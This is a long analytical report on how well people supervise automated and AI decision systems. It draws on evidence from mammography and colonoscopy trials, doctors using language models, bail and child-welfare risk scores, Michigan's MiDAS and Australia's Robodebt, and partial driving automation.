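An interim analysis of the first 39,996 women in the AI group shows how well the score concentrated the cancers.

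| AI risk score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The software failed to score the remaining 306 examinations, which had the usual double reading.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report results for the full trial of almost 106,000 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, or 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000 women. They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group, and the false-positive rates were nearly equal. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692.

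Screening can find more cancers without improving, because some tumours would never have caused harm. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next round, are a more telling measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93.

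The trial showed that AI-supported reading led to at most 20% more interval cancers, which was its aim. Whether it led to fewer is uncertain, because the result is compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, and specificity was 98.5% in both.

The gain in sensitivity should be interpreted with care, because screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. The AI group therefore ended up with 420 known cancers and the control group with 355, although the two groups should have been alike. Apart from chance, the most likely explanation is that most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been found within two years. Some were probably early tumours that a later screening would have caught at a more advanced stage, and others might never have caused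 harm. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, which is the kind screening is meant to find. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### What the Swedish radiologists added

MASAI is strong evidence that AI improved a service run by radiologists. No group of women relied on the AI alone, so the trial is much weaker evidence that radiologists using the AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

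In the interim results, the software flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. The radiologists recalled 189 of these women, of whom 136 had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, although their instructions were to recall every flagged woman unless the alarm was obviously false. Recalling all 490 automatically would have raised total recalls in the AI group by about a third. Some of the 301 may have had a cancer that appeared later, but most of the overrides probably spared healthy women further tests.

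At the low-risk end of the scale, radiologists read about 5,000 examinations for each cancer they found. If they had to review every AI output in the same way, three-quarters of their effort would go to examinations that yielded 2.5% of the cancers. MASAI used one reader for these examinations and added a second only where cancer was likely.

The AITIC trial in Spain went further and tested a procedure in which AI cleared low-risk examinations without a radiologist. It compared this procedure with ordinary double reading in the same 31,301 women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software cleared 19,917 examinations and two radiologists read the other 11,384 with AI support. The AI procedure reduced the radiologists' workload by 64% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women.

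Recalls also rose by about 15%, more than the trial's safety margin allowed. On its own, the software could only clear women, so the extra recalls came from examinations that radiologists read with its help. Removing radiologists from the easy cases did little visible harm, but radiologists using AI on the harder cases still had the old CAD problem of more false alarms.

Both trials depended on software that could identify where human attention would be useful, and a driverless car's software must do the same. A fleet operator could publish the equivalent of the Swedish table by reporting how many dangerous situations occurred on trips when the car did not request help.

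That evidence also has to come from the place where the system is used. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review of studies published up to 2025, notes that only one randomized trial, in one country with one AI system, had shown increased detection. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that British researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 NHS sites, without letting it affect care, and found that local images differed enough to require a new alarm threshold. On older images, the same software had caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The NHS has begun recruiting for a much larger trial in England, EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*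 (2026).

### Radiologists who check AI, and AI that checks radiologists

A clinician who sees the AI's answer before forming a judgment may adopt it. Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), which Sánchez reviews in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). They told 27 radiologists that a new AI would suggest a category for each mammogram on the standard scale of suspicion. The researchers had actually chosen the suggestions themselves, making them right for the first 10 images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

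| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who copied every suggestion on those 40 images would have scored 70%. The published percentages imply overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the middle group and 71% for the very experienced, so only the very experienced did better than the supposed AI. The two less experienced groups followed most of the wrong suggestions and rejected about a fifth of the right ones.

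The experiment exaggerates the danger in some ways. Clinics would soon stop using an AI that was wrong on 30% of images. No patient depended on the answers, and some of the errors were between neighbouring categories that might lead to the same care. The experiment also had no unaided readings, only readings with right or wrong suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 images the radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

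In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten NHS readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample of readers was very small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. Still, this is the most relevant result for a supervisor whose main job is to catch what the system misses.

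Radiologists can also make too little use of AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz had 180 radiologists assess chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' accuracy, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

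Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own impression. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image, so agreement between them made the radiologists more confident than it should have. The paper concludes that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital would usually do best to give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI.

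This is consistent with Dratsch's result. People can undervalue a system overall and still follow it in the cases where it is wrong, because they cannot tell which cases those are. Campagner's clinical datasets showed a similar mixture.

AI can also be used to check clinicians' decisions. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was above a set level, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this triple reading did better than conventional double reading. Because the radiologists decided before seeing the AI's output, the absence of an alarm could not make them less careful. A false alarm had to be discussed before it could lead to a recall. However, this arrangement saves no first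 readings, whereas MASAI saved nearly half.

Neither arrangement protects against a system that performs poorly overall. Hundreds of American hospitals used a commercial model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors and nurses had been receiving those alerts for years, but Sánchez points out that they saw them one patient at a time and could not judge an error rate that way. A remote assistant who handles single requests from many cars has the same problem, so a fleet also needs someone to analyse its records.

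### Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can highlight suspicious spots on the live video. In one randomized trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients examined with the software and 40.4% of those examined without it. In another, of 1,058 patients, the rates were 29.1% and 20.3%. Most of the gain in the first trial was in small adenomas, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients developed cancer.

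The old CAD programs also highlighted suspicious spots, but in much less favourable circumstances than those of colonoscopy. Doctors find adenomas in a fifth to a half of colonoscopies, so a good share of alarms can be useful. The doctor can also check a highlighted spot at once by moving the camera closer.

Doctors who come to rely on the highlighting may see less when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues tested for this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software, and counted only the colonoscopies performed without it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for differences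 between patients and centres.

The study does not prove that AI erodes medical skill, although it drew wide attention as proof. It did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and it had no comparison group of centres without it. The patients, the season or the working conditions may also have changed. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 afterwards, and doctors find less when they are hurried.

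Another reason for doubt is that the same doctors, when they used the software, found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, a smaller share than they had found without it three months earlier. If the software works as it did in the randomized trials, something other than lost skill must have lowered detection in that period. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a fifth of their detection rate.

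Budzyń's result is compatible with Bainbridge's argument that unused skills fade. The concern deserves a trial that randomly assigns doctors to work with or without the software for a year and then tests them all without it.

### Doctors with language models

A language model can produce a diagnosis and a fluent argument for it, which is harder to check than the highlighted spot or score that image-reading software gives. The best-known early trial, Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases with either their usual reference sources alone or those sources plus GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

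Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic score of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little from it because they asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later trials have found better results for doctors working with AI. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 doctors on managing patients' care rather than diagnosing them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores did not clearly differ from those of GPT-4 alone.

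How clinicians and AI work together seems to matter. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work with a model that produced its own diagnosis, compared it with theirs and showed where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the model's diagnosis came first, 82% when it came second and 75% with ordinary reference sources. The model alone scored 90%. These trials are good evidence that AI can help doctors perform better, but doctors using AI did not measurably outperform the model alone in any of them.

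In another trial, run in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Half of them received AI suggestions with serious mistakes planted in three of six cases. Sánchez reports that these doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions, and Qazi and colleagues put the average scores at 73% and 85% respectively. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it does show that AI errors can still mislead doctors after a course of that length.

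Sánchez suggests that the results differ from those in screening because a radiologist can check a mark by looking at the spot, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits most of the results. If it is right, human checking would suit some remote-assistance tasks far better than others. An assistant can confirm from a clear camera image that an object is an empty bag, but judging whether a car's whole plan for crossing a busy junction is safe is closer to making a diagnosis.

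Members of the public are worse than doctors at using a model's knowledge. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to assess a described illness with either one of three language models or their usual sources. The models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. Participants often left important details out of their descriptions and did not always use the right answer when the model gave it.

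### A safety net in Nairobi

Nearly all of these language-model trials used written cases. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied real patients at 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, took part in the study, so it was not independent.

The software AI Consult checked a clinician's notes as the clinician wrote them. It showed a green light for no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one. The clinician had to look at a red alert but kept the final decision. A study randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without AI Consult and collected data on 39,849 visits. Independent doctors reviewed the records of 5,666 of those visits. Clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

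At first, clinicians using AI Consult often left red alerts unresolved. Penda then had respected colleagues coach them, tracked how they responded to alerts and gave them feedback. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to about 20%, compared with about 40% in the group without AI Consult, where the software ran but its alerts were hidden from clinicians. Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red alerts, which suggests that they were learning from it.

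The reviewers judged written records, so some of the improvement may have been in note-taking. In the AI group, 3.8% of patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore gives stronger evidence of fewer errors in the records than of better patient health.

AI Consult avoids many of CAD's problems. It shows no alert when it finds nothing serious, and its alerts go to a clinician who has already examined the patient and begun to form a view. Remote assistance could work the same way, reversing the usual roles, with the car's software checking the human assistant's proposed path and giving a warning if it crosses an obstacle. Penda's experience suggests that the service's operator would also have to track how often assistants override those warnings, and how often they are right to.

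## Risk scores and automated decisions in government, 2010 to 2025

Courts and welfare agencies have produced far more data than clinics on how officials respond to software. Much of it concerns risk scores, which a statistical model calculates from a person's records to estimate, for example, how likely they are to miss a court date. An official sees the score, then makes the decision.

Agencies kept officials in charge partly because the law often required it and partly so that someone would answer for the result. A score may also leave out decisive information. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a Colorado county where the risk score reflects a family's past contact with child welfare services but not the latest report about the child. State law requires workers there to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse, however low the score.

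It is harder to establish whether officials use this freedom well. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviews the research on courts and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. This could mean that judges ignore good advice or sensibly reject bad advice. To tell which, a researcher has to know what would have happened if the judge had decided differently.

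### The outcomes nobody sees

When a judge releases a defendant before trial, court records later show whether the person returned to court and whether the police arrested them again. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody finds out what that person would have done, so the records can show wrongful releases but not unnecessary detentions. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

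The problem also distorts comparisons between judges and an algorithm. Suppose an algorithm would release a group of people, but judges released only some of them. Those released probably looked safer to the judges in ways the records don't capture, so judging the algorithm by their behaviour makes its choices look better than they are.

Similarly, if a remote assistant tells a car to wait, the fleet's records won't show whether the car could have gone ahead safely.

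### A randomized trial of bail scores

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports what it describes as the first real-world randomized trial of risk scores in criminal justice. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, a written promise to return to court.

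The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. It uses the person's age and eight or nine facts about their criminal history, and a separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Court staff calculated the scores for everyone but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and sometimes heard about the person's job and family.

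The scores barely changed the judge's decisions. The judge accepted a signature bond in 74.8% of the 943 cases without a printout and 74.4% of the 948 cases with one. The share of people who later committed a new crime was 28.0% without the printout and 27.3% with it. The scores may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores, but the data were preliminary.

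In a follow-up using slightly updated data, Ben-Michael and Greiner tested whether the decisions became more accurate. Randomization makes this comparison possible despite the missing outcomes. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people in each group would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 55 of those 70 without the scores and to 57 with the scores, unnecessary cash bail falls from 15 people to 13. The difference is still two if the true number isn't 70, because that number is the same in both groups apart from chance.

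By this method, the scores had no detectable effect on the judge's accuracy. They did have some influence on the judge's decisions, which matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 76% when the judge had.

Comparing the judge with the recommendation alone is harder because no group of defendants had their bail set by formula. Ben-Michael and Greiner therefore calculated the best and worst results that the formula could have produced. The formula would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. Its advantage in avoiding wrongful releases, if any, was too small to detect.

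Much of this apparent success for human discretion may be due to where the county set the formula's threshold. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and the judge imposed it in about 25%. A stricter rule will nearly always produce more unnecessary bail, even if it ranks people by risk just as well as a judge does. The county could have made the formula more lenient without involving a judge. The trial also evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills point out.

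### Sixty-two judges and their overrides

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, which removed the effect of the judge's strictness. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

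Because every judge saw the recommendations, Angelova and colleagues needed a different way to estimate the missing outcomes. The judges worked shifts, so cases were assigned to them largely by chance. Some judges released nearly everyone, so the misconduct rate among the people they released approximated the rate for a whole group of defendants if all were released. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for groups with different maximum risk scores to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release at each judge's own release rate.

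On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than random choice.

These figures depend heavily on the extended line. If Angelova and colleagues had instead allowed for the detained defendants all behaving well or all behaving badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. But other ways of drawing the line gave similar results, and many judges released enough people that the line didn't have to extend far.

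The good judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They had similar years of experience, although fewer had worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

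The number of interventions is therefore a poor measure of staff performance at a remote-assistance centre, since two assistants who reject the car's plan equally often may have opposite effects on safety.

Public pressure does not seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election followed many more recommendations to detain just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their earlier behavior. A recommendation can also protect a judge from blame. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright thinks this may be because the recommendation made leniency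 less risky for the judge.

### When an override is not a mistake

Bail judges in that city have a single legal aim, to release most people while limiting misconduct. Sentencing judges have several aims, so their errors are harder to identify.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing, which began in the early 2000s. The state hoped to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes out of prison. The system recommended an alternative to prison for defendants who scored just below the cutoff but not for those just above it, although the two groups were otherwise almost the same. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges still imprisoned more than half of the people recommended for an alternative.

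Stevenson and Doleac then compared defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after the change. Overall imprisonment for nonviolent crimes stayed the same, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Because the comparison covers whole groups, it does not require knowing what any one prisoner would have done if free. It can show whether the policy reduced crime, but not which of a judge's decisions were mistakes.

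Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so their scores were high, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. The scores raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendations, the increase would have been 15 points. A researcher who counted only reoffending would record much of this leniency as error, though many judges would consider it just. The published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), likewise attributes the lack of measurable gains to judges pursuing other aims.

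Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the risk scores, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

### Screening calls during a software fault

The evidence from child protection is more favourable to human discretion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, hotline workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, calculated from the family's records. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

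Some of the scores were wrong because a fault in the database queries entered zeros in place of information about the family. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. The fault provided a rare natural experiment, since no agency could ethically plant such errors in real child abuse cases.

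Workers often compensated when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigators' findings support these choices. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

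Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined 34% of all the investigations marked mandatory. When the mark was an error, they declined 43%, so they still accepted most of the false alarms. Some of those investigations may have been justified by what the caller said.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that two things helped. Workers could hear the allegation and open the original records, which were correct even when the score was not, and they knew how to read those records because they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. New workers who have always had a score might do worse, as Bainbridge warned about the second generation of plant operators.

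The workers may not have noticed that any particular score was wrong. A family with an underestimated score probably had a worse history or a more alarming report, and a worker who paid attention to those would have investigated anyway. That still protects a child, but it is less useful for finding the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the information behind each score.

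Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues examined four years of decisions in the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). They estimated by simulation that if the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20 percentage points. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers described looking at the whole situation and allowing for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. A smaller gap does not prove that workers chose the right children to investigate, and the study's results on accuracy were less clear-cut.

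### The Colorado experiment

Grimon and Mills provide the strongest evidence in this group, because they randomly assigned families and measured what happened to the children. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers discussed new reports and agreed which families to investigate. For a random half of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that summarized the family's history. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases when they could look it up.

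Grimon and Mills then obtained statewide hospital records, which avoid most of the missing-outcome problem because a child's injury appears in them whether or not anyone investigated the family. Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury. The share of children with extremely bad outcomes, the worst 1% on an index of possible maltreatment, fell by 60%.

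The results are less certain than those percentages suggest. The fall in injuries is just short of statistical significance at the usual standard (p = 0.068), and the other five kinds of hospital visit in the index also fall short, most by a wider margin. The combined index is significant (p = 0.046), but Grimon and Mills had specified only its components in advance, not how to combine them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. All six measures moved in the right direction, and the results held when they combined the measures in other ways, although the simplest count of visits was borderline.

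The teams seem to have made better choices when they had the score, although they did not investigate more families or simply pick those with high scores. Investigators found injuries more often when the team had seen the score, and the children whom the team decided not to investigate later did better. Teams with the score also wrote more in their notes about who had custody, who else lived in the home and what had changed recently. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation.

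That is augmentation, since people did better with the algorithm than without it. It is less certain whether they also did better than the algorithm would have done alone, because state law prevented a trial of the algorithm alone. Grimon and Mills instead calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favoured the algorithm by assuming that no child outside this group would have come to more harm than they actually did. For children in the group whom workers hadn't investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigation.

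Assuming realistic benefits, the teams with the score did better than this generous version of the algorithm, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's claim that people using the algorithm would outperform automation is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence on who would have been investigated is firmer. The algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than workers alone did, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to their children.

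The trial also suggests that the score helped workers. They investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children when they didn't have the score, but this gap largely disappeared when they did. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency removed people from many decisions. From October 2013 to August 2015, its MiDAS software searched the records of employers and claimants for signs of benefit fraud. Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020) uses court documents and interviews with lawyers to describe the process. The software sent a questionnaire to an online mailbox that many people had no reason to check. They had ten days to answer before it sent a letter charging them with fraud. After another 30 days, the state could start taking money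 from their wages and tax refunds.

The false accusations affected about 40,000 people, who later won a $20 million settlement, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The school puts the system's error rate at 93%. This often-repeated figure comes from a partial review reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state's final review, reproduced by Michigan Public (2017), covered 62,784 cases in which the person had not appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of these, and the state reversed 85% of the computer's fraud findings.

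The other 22,589 cases had some staff involvement. IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* gives their error rate as 44%. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), a progress report from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, supports a figure of about that size. The agency had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 47.5%.

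The error rate was half as high in the cases staff handled, but the two sets of cases differed from the start. In *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency explained that the staff cases had also involved contact with the claimant. People who never saw the questionnaire could not explain themselves, and their cases were probably decided automatically. Some of the difference may therefore be due to the claimants' answers, and an automated system that made sure it reached people might have achieved part of the same improvement.

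The figures also leave out suspicions that staff examined and dropped before any finding of fraud. Those cases would be the best evidence of what staff contributed. The reviews show how many errors remained after staff were involved, but not the correction rate.

In 72% of the reversed staff cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned money in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would appear to have worked in March. Federal officials later disallowed the practice. Averaging accounts for about 34 of the 47.5 percentage points in the interim reversal rate, so only about 13% of the cases reviewed were reversed because of other problems. The staff's errors came mostly from applying the same bad rule as the computer to the same data.

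The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly wage figures, which employers were often slow to do. So some of the people it cleared may have broken the rules, but accusing them without adequate evidence was still an error.

### Robodebt

Australia made almost the same mistake on a larger scale. The government had long compared the income people reported to its welfare agency each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. When the two didn't match, staff investigated and could ask the employer for payslips. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which began in earnest in 2016, software did most of this work and the recipient had to disprove the debt. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

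If a person did not supply payslips, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next six, had an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat them as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and would demand repayment.

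In 2019 the Australian government conceded in court that it could not lawfully base a debt on income averaging alone. It had claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme, known as Robodebt, "neither fair nor legal".

Robodebt removed human checks that would have prevented many of the false debts, because an employee who obtained the payslips would have seen which months the person had worked. Accounts of the scheme often focus on this change, but the government also shifted the burden of proof to the recipient, made averaging routine and greatly increased the number of cases at the same time. It kept no comparison group under the old system, so nobody can say how much of the harm came from removing the checks.

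Michigan's experience suggests that restoring an official's review at the end of the process would have achieved little if the official saw only the averaged figures. The royal commission heard that frontline staff warned their managers that the debts were wrong, but they had no power to stop the scheme, and it continued until late 2019.

### Information, time and feedback

The officials who did best had information that the model lacked. Allegheny's workers could hear the caller and read the correct records, and Colorado's teams knew the new allegation. Michigan's staff often had only the averaged wages. The extra information also has to be relevant to the decision, and the official has to know how much weight to give it. The bail judges had plenty of extra information, but most of them used it badly.

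Time probably matters too. The bail judges usually decided from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. Colorado's teams talked until they all agreed, and about a quarter of their discussions took 15 minutes or more. Nearly all of the measured benefit came from those longer discussions. But they were also about the more complicated cases, where a summary of the family's history would be most useful, so the extra time may not have caused the benefit.

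The case for feedback is weaker than it might seem. Bail judges get lopsided feedback, because they hear about the people they released who committed crimes but never about the people they detained who would have been harmless. This may explain why a single violent case made some of them stricter. Colorado's teams did well without seeing the hospital records that showed their success. Feedback may matter more for organizations than for individuals, since Michigan discovered the scale of its errors only when it reviewed tens of thousands of past cases.

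A remote assistant for a stopped car can have some of the advantages of the Colorado teams. The car can usually wait for a minute or two, and a person may understand a police officer's gesture that the software has misread. But if the screen shows only the software's interpretation of the scene, the assistant is in much the same position as Michigan's staff. A fleet operator could also assign requests to assistants at random and compare the outcomes, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges. The operator would then learn which assistants improve on the car's decisions, which it cannot tell from how often they intervene.

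## Cars with a human supervisor on board, 2015 to 2026

A person supervising a moving car usually has a few seconds to decide what to do, whereas Colorado's social workers could discuss a family for a quarter of an hour. Some of the people monitoring cars are ordinary owners whose cars have partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Others are safety drivers, whom companies pay to sit in test cars and take over when the software fails.

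### Partial automation and crash rates

Tesla released Autopilot, the best-known partial automation system, in October 2015. By 2023, more than half of new vehicle lines offered a similar system, according to *Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. A safety benefit seemed plausible because studies had found that drivers using adaptive cruise control keep longer gaps and brake hard less often, and continuous steering might keep an inattentive driver in the lane.

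Simple crash rates can't show whether the benefit is real, because people mostly use these systems on motorways, which are safer to begin with. Interstates carried 26% of the miles Americans drove in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes. A carmaker that compares miles with the system on to all other miles will find an advantage even if the system does nothing. Cicchino cites an analysis by Goodall that adjusted Tesla's figures for motorway driving and found a smaller gap in crash rates with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

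Cicchino used police-reported crashes from 17 states between 2013 and 2022 to compare Nissan Rogues and several BMW models that had partial automation with similar cars that did not. On motorways, Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking. They also had 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with only lane-departure prevention. Both results were of borderline statistical significance. The BMWs' 11% reduction in lane-departure crashes could easily be due to chance.

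Nissan Rogues with partial automation had 43% fewer rear-end crashes and 31% fewer lane-departure crashes even on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use the system and its steering often doesn't work. Something other than the automation, such as better headlights or more careful owners, therefore probably explains much of the apparent benefit in the Nissan figures.

The check isn't conclusive, because Cicchino knew how far the cars had travelled but not on which roads. If buyers of the optional system did more of their driving on motorways, they would have fewer crashes on local streets because they drove there less, and the true benefit on motorways would be larger than the measured one. But people use these systems little, which is a reason to doubt a large benefit. Drivers in a trial of Volvo's system that Cicchino cites had it on for an average of 8% to 20%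 of their motorway miles. If Rogue owners used theirs as little, and crashes were spread evenly over those miles, even a system that prevented every crash while engaged could have lowered the motorway crash rate by at most about a fifth.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. The Highway Loss Data Institute, IIHS's sister organization, found in 2021 that emergency braking reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 8% on the Rogue and 13% on the BMWs. Adding partial automation did not reduce these claims further on either. In 2024, IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats".

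Cicchino concludes only that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The systems in the study were early designs, and the number of crashes was small. Even a much better system would have limited scope, since only 6% of police-reported crashes in 2021 were rear-end or unintended lane-departure crashes on interstates.

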